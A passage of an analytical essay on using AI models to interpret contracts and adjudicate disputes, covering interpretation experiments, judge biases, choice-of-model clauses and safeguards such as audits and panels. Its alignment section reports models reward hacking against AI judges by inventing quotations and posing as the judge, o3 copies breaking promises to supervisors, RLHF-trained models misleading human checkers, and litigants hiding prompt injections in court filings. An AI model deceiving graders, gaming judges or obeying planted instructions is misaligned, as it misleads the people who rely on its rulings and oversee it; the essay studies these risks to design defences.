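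Arbel and Hoffman accept this limit. They guess that in most live disputes the parties had agreed on the point or would have done so. That seems optimistic. Parties have good reason to settle when their contract has a predictable answer, so the disputes that reach an arbitrator are probably harder than the ones in the experiment.

### The critics, and which objections the experiment answers

The experiment is partly a reply to *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026). Grimmelmann and his coauthors argue that researchers have not shown that language models interpret legal texts reliably, or that the models' answers measure meaning at all. They argue that an experiment cannot settle the second point because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning".

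The hidden terms provide a ground truth for what the parties wrote, so the experiment answers the objection on that question, but not on what a vague word in the agreement means. If someone hid the phrase "subject to reasonable adjustment" and a model recovered it perfectly, the jar companies would still not know whether a 60% cut was reasonable.

Grimmelmann and colleagues reexamined a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. One OpenAI model rated "second" more than 100 times as likely as "first", but a later version favored "first" by more than two to one. It also switched answers depending on whether the sentence referred to "the filing" or "the date of the filing". These models were from the GPT-3.5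 era, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the test is still worth running.

Jonathan Choi, another critic, ran a similar test on newer models. He gave them five contested legal questions and reworded each one 2,000 times. Arbel and Hoffman calculated from his figures that GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3% of the rewordings for two questions, 2–9% for a third, and roughly 30–50% for the other two.

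Part of this instability may come from how researchers measure it. For one of Choi's questions, the probabilities the model assigned to the first word of its answer implied that the verdict would change at least 28% of the time, while its stated confidence implied at most 3.5%. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines more generally whether sensitivity to wording is a flaw in the models or a product of how researchers evaluate them.

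Arbel and Hoffman also reply that people disagree with each other. On questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich, a typical person's rating was 21–23 points away from the average human rating, and GPT-4.1's was about 20 points away. This shows that the model is not an especially odd reader, but it doesn't answer Choi's objection that a model may change its verdict when a lawyer rewords the question. Human judges may do that too, but the taco ratings don't measure how often.

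Their own results suggest that the wording of the question still matters. They asked the models about the 145 contracts in two separate sessions, first whether one party should win and then whether the other should. The two answers were consistent about 85% of the time, so the verdict depended on which party the question named in roughly one dispute in seven.

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, object to judges asking a chatbot for the ordinary meaning of a word. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people like, which may not match how people use the word. A judge can also unknowingly word a question in a way that produces the answer they prefer. When Waldon and colleagues made subtle changes to neutral-looking questions, a chatbot gave opposite answers. They tested only one small open model, so their result demonstrates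 the risk but does not estimate its size. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) also found that changing the format of a question could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and that models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's.

The hidden-term experiment doesn't resolve this objection. Predicting a clause in a loan agreement is a different task from reporting what people mean by "landscaping", the word at issue in a US insurance case. The researchers also had no reason to slant their questions, whereas a litigant does. Waldon and colleagues suggest using models to look for arguments a judge has overlooked. This is safer, because the judge can check an argument without trusting the model that produced it.

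Arbel and Hoffman would treat a model's prediction as evidence. In a case like Bottles, the supplier might report that a model gives an 87% probability that the forecast was binding. The supplier would have to disclose the model, version, prompt and settings, and the buyer could then run its own version of the query. Arbel and Hoffman do not recommend that judges or arbitrators use models to draft their decisions, and they write that their experiments would not support it. They are more open to AI arbitrators for small disputes in which both sides chose the process.

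### Choosing the model in advance

If each side can pick a model after the dispute begins, each will pick one that agrees with it. To prevent this, Arbel and Hoffman propose a *choice-of-model clause*, a contract term that names the AI model whose reading will count if the contract is ambiguous or doesn't address the issue. A good clause would also specify the prompt and the tools the model may use, since a model that can search the web might find news about the dispute. Contracts already refer to outside sources, and some name the dictionary that will define disputed words.

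Models go out of date much faster than dictionaries. Arbel and Hoffman would let an undated reference to a model cover its later versions, unless the parties specify the original. Either choice is risky, because the developer may retire the original, and a later version may read the contract differently, as happened with the prenuptial agreement.

The parties could also name a panel of models, but models tend to make the same mistakes. All six models got the same five of the 119 contracts wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, the chance of all six getting even one of the same contracts wrong would have been about one in 2,000. A panel also needs a rule for ties, because no answer had a majority on eight of the contracts.

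Such a clause would be most useful before anyone signs. Both sides could ask the named model how it would decide various problems and correct any answer they disliked. If they saw an answer and left it alone, a court could fairly treat their silence as acceptance. But one side may have disliked the answer and kept quiet to save the deal, so a court would need to know whether both sides saw the answer and whether they tried to negotiate over it.

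Hoffman has also described a bolder version, in the American Arbitration Association's *How AI Is Changing Contract Law with Dave Hoffman*. The parties would write a short, informal agreement and name a model as its "compiler". The model would then generate a term whenever a dispute required one. He isn't sure this will ever happen.

Grimmelmann and colleagues doubt that parties can specify a method in enough detail. If small differences in wording change the result, the clause has to state the exact question, which the parties can't write without knowing what the dispute will be about. If they do know, they could negotiate the answer instead. This objection is right for problems the parties can foresee. A choice-of-model clause is more useful for problems they can't foresee, if it includes a neutral way to write the question. For example, each side could draft a question, and the case would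 go to a person if the model's answers differ.

### Comparing models with judges

Deciding a whole case involves more than predicting how a clause will be read, and the lack of agreed correct answers is a bigger problem. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude the briefs in 37 US Supreme Court cases, and it reached the same result as the Court in 27 of them (73%). Where they differed, he often found Claude more persuasive. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that this means he could no longer use the Court's decisions to measure Claude's accuracy.

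A model's rate of agreement with a court can also overstate its ability. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5 and three other models on every case argued in the Court's 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated their performance. This can happen when a court reverses most of the decisions it reviews. If it reverses 70% of them, a program that always predicts "reversed" scores 70% without reading any of the cases.

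Experiments avoid this problem by changing one feature of a case and checking whether the decision changes. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent, though legally only the precedent should have affected the outcome.

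The judges did almost the opposite of what the law required. Changing the defendant shifted the rate at which they upheld the decision by 45 percentage points, while the precedent had no detectable effect. GPT-4o followed the precedent and was not swayed by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt it to decide more like the judges.

*Silicon Formalism*, their 2026 follow-up, used another case from an earlier experiment, in which 61 federal judges had decided which state's law applied to a claim over a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges gave it 52% of the time.

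These results can support opposite conclusions about whether models or human judges decide cases better. A Washington Post piece, quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, described the choice as "the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom". On the first view, a judge who lets a likeable defendant off is making an error that the model avoids. On the second, judges sometimes depart from a rule because following it would produce a bad result that its drafters did not foresee. Posner does not expect models to replace judges soon, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on his April 2026 lecture.

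Strict rule-following is a virtue in most contract disputes. Companies set their prices assuming that deadlines will be enforced, and an arbitrator who bends a deadline for the more likeable side makes every contract less certain. But contract law also has doctrines, such as unconscionability, that require a judge to consider fairness. The experiments show that the models ignored sympathy when the law made it irrelevant, but not whether they give hardship the right weight when the law makes it relevant. Interpreting "reasonable" in the jar contract requires that kind of judgment.

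### Order, length and a preference for familiar writing

Language models can be biased even if, like GPT-4o, they are not swayed by sympathy. Developers often use them to grade the output of other models, and researchers have found several biases in these graders that would also matter in arbitration.

One factor that can affect a model's decision is the order of presentation. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, describes how a model's choice between two options can depend on which comes first. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested whether GPT models' judgments in criminal cases depended on the order of the evidence and on whether someone had asked for an interim opinion. Both affected the models, as they do human judges. The effects were weaker in GPT-5.2, but changing the instructions did not reliably remove them.

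The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that all 14 model judges tested were susceptible to framing, and that some model families leaned toward agreeing with a statement and others toward rejecting it. A model that tends to agree may answer yes to both "Was the 60% cut reasonable?" and "Was the 60% cut unreasonable?", even though the two questions should get opposite answers.

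Language models acting as judges can also favor longer answers. In an older test, published in 2024 as *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, a GPT-4 model compared answers in pairs. One competing model's win rate rose from 23% to 64% when it was asked to be wordy instead of concise. An arbitrator with this bias would favor the party whose AI agent wrote the longer brief.

Finally, models tend to favor their own writing. *Play Favorites* (2025), by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, compared the scores given by nine model judges with human ratings of the same answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified, and also favored answers from models in their own family. Some self-preference is deserved, because a strong model's own answer is often the best one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, used questions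 with checkable answers to separate deserved from undeserved self-preference. Stronger models were wrong less often, but favored their own answers more strongly when they were.

If the sauce maker's AI agent writes its brief with the same model that the arbitration service uses, the sauce maker may therefore have an advantage unrelated to the merits of its case about the jars. The supplier could respond by switching to that model too, which is one way agents might adapt to a judge.

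Order and framing are fairly easy to check. The service can run each case twice, swapping the order of the parties' submissions, and send the case to a person if the winner changes. Length limits help with long briefs. Self-preference is harder to correct because the service would have to know who or what wrote each submission. It is better to use a judge from a different model family than either party's agent.

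### Accuracy and consistency

A judge is accurate if the decisions are right, and consistent if the same case always gets the same decision. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) measures how stable a model's judgments are when the prompt changes, and separately measures how well they agree with people's. A model can be very consistent without being accurate. On the price question in Bottles, 81 of the models' 84 attempts gave the same answer, and all 84 were wrong.

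The opposite problem is a model that usually gets the right answer but can't be relied on to repeat it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question. A judge who is right 97% of the time, and whose errors are independent, would get five cases in a row right about 86% of the time. Most of the wrong answers involved images, so a model reading a contract may do better, but contract disputes are also much harder than the exam's questions.

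Consistency matters most when many people have the same claim. Suppose an AI adjudicator decides the 240 supplier claims from the weekend of 12,000 purchases, and the suppliers should all win. If it is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, about seven suppliers lose for no reason related to their cases. If it is perfectly consistent, the suppliers either all win or all lose. Wrongly rejecting all 240 claims would do far more harm, but the error would be easier to notice, and one successful appeal could correct it for everyone.

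Developers can reduce inconsistency by turning off the random element in how a model picks its words. This doesn't make the answers more accurate, and they may still vary. Arbel and Hoffman cite a study in which accuracy varied by up to 15% across repeated runs with settings that should have given identical results.

Inconsistency can at least serve as a warning. If a model changes its verdict in 40 of 100 rewordings of a case, the service should send the dispute to a person. If the verdict changes in only 2, the wording probably isn't determining it, but the verdict can still be wrong.

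### What a model could say about the jars

The jar contract is harder than most of the contracts in these tests. The glass trade has customs, but hardly anyone has experience with supply contracts that two AI agents wrote overnight, and the models learned mostly from contracts that people wrote. A model asked how far the sauce maker may cut its order would probably give the usual limit in supply contracts, which might well be the supplier's 10%. The experiments suggest that this is a good guess if the deal was normal. If the agents had agreed on something unusual, the models' accuracy might be closer to 60%, and a reader couldn't tell from the answer which kind of deal it was.

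There may also be no right answer. The agents settled on a vague phrase, perhaps because neither would accept the other's figure, and no person at either company had a view about it. A model can still predict what two typical companies would have agreed, and an arbitrator could reasonably start from that prediction, but it is weak evidence of what these two companies agreed.

The arbitrator can find out how much a prediction depends on the contract by borrowing the experiment's methods:

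1. Ask several models how large a cut the contract allows, first with the contract and then without it. If the answer is 10% both times, it describes the trade and adds little about this deal.
2. Change a term that ought to matter, and ask again. If the sauce maker had paid $1.40 a jar instead of $1.20, it might have been paying for flexibility, and a model that reads the contract as a whole should allow a larger cut.
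3. Hide a few terms whose content is known, such as the payment period, and see whether the models can recover them. If they can't, their prediction about the disputed phrase deserves little weight.
4. Ask whether the sauce maker may cut its order by 60%, and separately whether the supplier may refuse. Discard the prediction if the answers conflict.

Even if the prediction passes all four tests, Arbel and Hoffman would be reluctant to rely on it for an unusual deal unless the parties had asked for it in a choice-of-model clause. The jar companies had no such clause, so the sauce maker can argue that the prediction should count only as evidence of trade custom, which it can rebut with its own messages and testimony from other buyers.

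The same models would have been more useful to the companies before the contract took effect. If the models' readings of the phrase had ranged from 10% to 60%, the agents could have replaced the phrase with a number, or stopped and asked a manager for one.

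## Do AI adjudicators create new alignment problems?

In this setting, an AI agent is aligned if it serves its principal within the law, and an AI adjudicator is aligned if it applies the parties' agreement and the law. Either can fail without the other. For example, an agent might lie to get its principal a refund, or an adjudicator might favor whichever side writes more fluently. These failures can also make each other worse, because agents adapt to whatever the adjudicator rewards. Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that using law to control AI agents becomes circular once AI agents also write and interpret the law.

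The alignment concern is that an AI adjudicator's mistakes could push agents or adjudicators in a bad direction without anyone noticing. A wrong ruling is not enough in itself, since every judge makes mistakes. Human courts also have most of these problems, so it matters what changes when copies of one AI judge decide every case.

### Learning to please the judge

An agent provider that trains its agent on the results of past disputes, or keeps whichever version wins most often, rewards favorable rulings rather than honesty. If the adjudicator makes predictable mistakes, an agent that exploits them wins more often, so later versions will exploit them more, even if nobody at the provider intends this.

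Researchers have seen models learn to exploit AI judges during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style math problems with a weaker model as its judge. The judge kept approving more answers even after the share of correct ones began to fall. The model had learned to sound authoritative, declare problems flawed, and insert comments posing as the judge's own. Such habits can also work on other judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against AI judges learned strategies that also scored well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark that uses AI judges.

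Commercial incentives can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned models to win over simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

In those experiments, a model could pick up a winning habit without any idea of who was judging it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, the program that scores its work. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and trained two copies of each on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way around. Each copy then had to promise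 a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed that tool to finish a coding job. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the copies broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model faced pressure to falsify reports.

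This is good evidence that training can produce a model that prioritizes its grader over its developer, but weaker evidence about how today's buying agents would treat an arbitrator. The versions of o3 all came from a single training run and had received no safety training, and the tasks were mostly short coding problems. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in use as a grader, so an adjudicator could plausibly count too, but they did not test one. The result would apply best to an agent whose provider trains it heavily on rulings.

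If companies choose between procurement agents by comparing how often each one wins disputes, the persuasive ones will spread even if nobody trains on a ruling. Few purchases probably end in a dispute now, so rulings would be a tiny part of any agent's training, but selection needs much less data than training does.

An AI trained to win approval can mislead human judges too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers. After training on human approval, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming. Lawyers also learn what a particular judge likes, but they have to start again with the next judge, whereas an agent that learns the habits of a widely used AI adjudicator can exploit them in every case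 that adjudicator hears.

### One model on both sides and the bench

A judge relies on each side to point out the other's errors. That works badly if the buyer's agent, the seller's agent and the adjudicator all run on the same model. Suppose each has a 10% chance of missing a hidden fee in a contract. All three would miss one fee in 1,000 if their errors were independent, but one in 10 if they always missed the same fees.

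Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the models may already have seen some of the answers, which would distort those figures. Kolt warns of a "legal monoculture" if a handful of models supply the reasoning for most legal work.

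Whether models agree too much depends on the level of agreement they are compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that both fail hard questions will agree more than chance predicts, even if they have nothing else in common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, allowed for this by grouping questions by how much 100 human readers disagreed about each one. Difficulty explained at most about a third of the accuracy that a panel of models lost through shared errors. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty for models, though, because a question can be easy for people and hard for models. But the reason the judges all made the same mistake matters little to a party who wrongly loses a dispute.

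There is a better reply for disputes about meaning. If the adjudicator and both jar companies' agents would read "reasonable adjustment" as 10%, there is a decent argument that the contract meant 10%, because a shared reading can be evidence of an agreement. But a shared reading can't settle a question of fact, such as whether anyone could have made the traveler's connection, and it doesn't help a principal who reasonably understood the words differently.

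Human judges share blind spots too, since many have similar training and backgrounds, but their errors seem to overlap less. By Kohli's measure, nine models provided only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for human readers. When human judges disagree about a standard clause, an appeal court has a reason to step in. Copies of one model would mostly agree, so a misreading could be applied to every contract containing that clause before anyone objected. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automated the recovery of welfare payments, as a case of large-scale harm without adequate legal control.

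### Text written to sway the judge

Like any judge, an AI adjudicator reads documents written by interested parties. A language model receives both those documents and its own instructions as text, so a party may hide a command in a filing, much as a seller can hide one in a web page.

Hidden instructions to AI have already appeared in court filings. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes a plaintiff suing the New York Bariatric Group who hid text in a filing instructing any AI system that read it to rule for him. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and took away his right to file electronically, which may be the first such sanction in the US. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that he responded by hiding more instructions. A Louisiana judge, Scott Schlegel, had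 warned a year earlier about parties giving a court's software guidance "that the judge never sees".

These attempts failed. In Brazil, a court's own AI system flagged hidden text in a filing, and the lawyers had to pay a $16,000 fine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. But people mostly hear about attempts that someone caught. Techdirt also reports that when lawyers ran their own tests, some models quickly detected planted text and others did not.

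The best reply is that hidden text leaves evidence. An adjudication service can check that its software reads only what a person would see, and a party who gets caught may lose the case and pay a fine. These checks do not stop a party from writing visible text that exploits a model's tendencies, which is harder to forbid because briefs are meant to persuade.

Hidden instructions are a new problem because an AI adjudicator can follow text that a human judge would never notice. Human judges can take bribes or give in to threats, but each attempt is risky and reaches only one judge. If the adjudicator is a widely available model, a party could privately test thousands of drafts on it and then use the best one in every case. Because the same model decides many cases, a single fix also protects all later ones.

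### Who the judge works for

Whoever builds, chooses or pays for an AI adjudicator may care who wins. A marketplace wants to keep its large sellers, and a developer would prefer rulings that don't blame its own agents. Either could adjust the adjudicator or choose the version whose results are more convenient. Kolt expects that companies developing AI agents could direct them to enforce some laws and ignore others to suit their business. This prediction concerns more advanced systems, and there is no public evidence that anyone has rigged an AI arbitrator.

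An adjudicator can favor its maker without being instructed to. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistakes. If the traveler with the useless $480 ticket makes a claim against the agent provider, an adjudicator running on the same model as the agent may find the choice of flight reasonable because it would have made the same choice. A model's measured preference for its own writing could add to this effect.

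Companies influence human arbitration in similar ways. DoorDash moved its couriers' cases to an organization whose rules DoorDash's lawyers had worked on, and arbitrators may hope for repeat business. But bias in a single AI adjudicator affects everyone's cases, not just those heard by one arbitrator. If the adjudicator wrongly favors sellers in an extra 2% of 100,000 disputes worth $150 each, buyers lose $300,000, and no individual buyer could detect the bias.

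On the other hand, software is much easier to test for favoritism than a human judge, who can't forget a case and hear it again. An auditor can run 1,000 cases twice, swapping the parties' names the second time, and count how many rulings change. The auditor needs access to the exact version that decides the cases, which a company with something to hide will be reluctant to give. Swapping names also won't reveal a tendency to excuse a certain kind of mistake. An agent provider's model should not decide disputes about that provider's agents, because that is the clearest conflict of interest.

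### Rulings that train the next judge

The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on past construction awards. If it trains a new version on awards the old one drafted, the old one's mistakes will look like settled practice. Agents will then write contracts to suit those rulings, which makes the mistakes harder to see. People will also decide fewer cases. Lawyers usually handle small disputes before large ones, so if software takes all the small ones, fewer people will learn to recognize a bad ruling.

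Kolt writes that AI systems might change rules faster than people can follow them, or give reasons that people cannot understand. People would then take part in the legal system without really being able to question it, a risk Kolt calls "legal disempowerment". Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is a small example of the circularity, since several Claude models helped to write it and Claude is also its main reader.

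This is the most speculative of the arguments. Kolt's article is mainly about systems more capable than humans, and nobody has measured this kind of drift in arbitration. Human law also builds on its own past rulings, and courts do eventually overturn bad ones. An arbitration service can slow the drift by keeping a separate collection of human decisions and testing each new version against it. Awards also do not usually bind later arbitrators, but most are private, so outsiders cannot check them. A critic can compare one human court's rulings with another's, but if copies of one AI judge decide everything, the critic can compare their rulings only with older ones.

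### How good rulings could keep agents honest

Making rulings easier to obtain could also improve how agents behave. Suppose a hotel gains $30 whenever its AI agent conceals a fee and loses $300 whenever a guest wins a ruling against it. If a complaint takes a day's work, perhaps one guest in 20 wins a ruling. The expected cost of concealing a fee is then $15, so doing it is profitable. If a complaint takes five minutes and one guest in five wins, the expected cost rises to $60, and the hotel has a reason to make its agent honest.

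Predictable rulings let an agent check its plans in advance. For example, it could ask how an adjudicator would treat a concealed fee and then disclose the fee, which costs everyone less than a dispute.

The o3 experiment gives this idea some support. When the later version believed that its grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, less often than the early version did. So accurate rulings might restrain even an agent that cares only about winning. Kolt compares such an agent to the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who follows the law only to avoid its penalties. But this agent has no reason to behave well when it expects no complaint or can fool the adjudicator. Kolt would prefer agents that treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described, but nobody knows how to build them reliably.

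Rulings also need to affect whoever can change the agent. If a provider never pays for its agent's mistakes, even perfect rulings give it little reason to fix them.

### Does adversarial argument protect the judge?

One proposed safeguard is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced in AI safety research in 2018. Two AI systems argue against each other, and a person or a weaker AI system picks the winner. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Legal disputes already have two opposing sides, so experiments on debate are directly relevant to whether an AI adjudicator can rely on the parties' agents to correct each other.

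Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their math experiment. One copy of the model solved a problem, another argued that the solution was wrong, and the weaker judge decided. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. With a critic, the reliability of the judge's rulings stayed about the same for most of the training. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers.

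The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers had to cap its critiques at 150 words. When the judge could do little reasoning of its own, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Telling it to be honest and to confirm correct solutions made no difference in the end, because the rewards had more influence. Math problems also have definite answers, and debate may do much less to protect a judge who has to decide what "reasonable" means.

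*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for debate to help a judge. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Debate helped the judge in the three of five model pairs that met these conditions. It had no effect in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked far less for itself once a critic had spoken. An adjudicator in the flight case should therefore look up the airport's minimum connection time, whatever the travel site's agent says about it.

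People seem to benefit from debate more reliably than weaker AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, and about half of them started with a false belief. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Even after reading a debate, people did not do much better than a coin flip, so a reviewer helped by debate still needs expertise.

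### Panels of different models

Suppose three AI adjudicators are each right 90% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 72.9% of cases and exactly two are right in another 24.3%, so the panel is right 97.2% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the panel is right only 90% of the time, no better than one adjudicator. Over the 240 supplier claims, the panel would make about seven wrong rulings if errors are independent and 24 if they are shared.

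Panels of current models are closer to the bad case than their variety suggests. Kohli had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence followed from another, which is part of what a contract dispute requires. The number of independent votes in a panel is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel has about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of extra judges could raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another set of questions, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

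Several of those models are now old, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result: ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Choosing different model families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. An arbitration service should measure how often its judges make the same mistakes rather than assume that using different brands prevents this.

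The judges should also vote before they discuss a case. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar models, outnumbered judges switched to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In mixed panels, the reverse was true. Paying judges to agree, as Kleros does, would give outnumbered judges another reason to switch. A panel is most useful for sending a case to a person when the judges disagree. Agreement among the judges is much weaker evidence that a ruling is right.

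### Test cases and random rehearings

An arbitration service can test an AI adjudicator by including cases with known answers, such as old disputes with a clear result or contracts with one agreed term hidden, among its ordinary cases. These cases can reveal a decline in accuracy after an update, or a bias toward one kind of party. Their main limit is that cases with known answers tend to be easy. A model may also recognize a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and sided with the user. To make recognition less likely, the planted cases must look like ordinary ones, and the service should keep replacing them.

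People can check an AI adjudicator on its real caseload by rehearing a random sample of its rulings. If 2% of rulings are wrong, a random sample of 149 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong ruling (1 − 0.98^149). The chance of catching one is lower, because reviewers will miss some errors.

| Share of rulings that are wrong | Chance of catching an error if reviewers recognize all of them | Chance if they recognize 70% |
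|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 10% |
| 1% | 78% | 65% |
| 2% | 95% | 88% |
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 99.5% |

The sample hardly needs to grow with the caseload. If each rehearing costs $300, 149 of them cost $44,700, or 45 cents per ruling for a service that decides 100,000 cases. A sample that size would make no sense for the 240 supplier claims alone, because it would mean rehearing more than half of them.

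The main weakness, shown in the top row of the table, is that a random audit will probably miss planted text that swings one ruling in 1,000. The service should also rehear suspicious-looking cases, such as those where a party wins far more often than similar parties do. Reviewers need enough time, since the people in Wen and colleagues' experiment had only minutes and were easy to mislead. Reviewers should also see both sides' arguments and reach their own decision before they read the adjudicator's.

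### Value caps and the right to a human

A value cap limits the damage from one bad ruling, but not from a bad ruling that the adjudicator repeats. In the weekend of 12,000 purchases, a claim of $150 on each contract would be far below any sensible cap, but the claims would total $1.8 million. The cap should apply to the total amount that depends on the same question, as it does in the jar companies' clause. If that total exceeds the cap, a person could decide the question once, and the AI adjudicator could apply the answer to each contract.

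A right to a human decision helps most in unusual cases, like that of the supplier who gave a discount in exchange for the disputed clause. It does less for people who don't realize that a ruling was wrong. Patients rarely appeal health insurers' decisions, which suggests that many people who do realize it won't ask for a human decision either. Random rehearings are still necessary because they don't depend on anyone complaining.

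The right must also be affordable. For a $150 claim, that means a short review with a small refundable deposit, not a $2,000 hearing. For the right to be real, the reviewer must be free to reach a different result and must decide personally, as the Quebec court required of the arbitrator.
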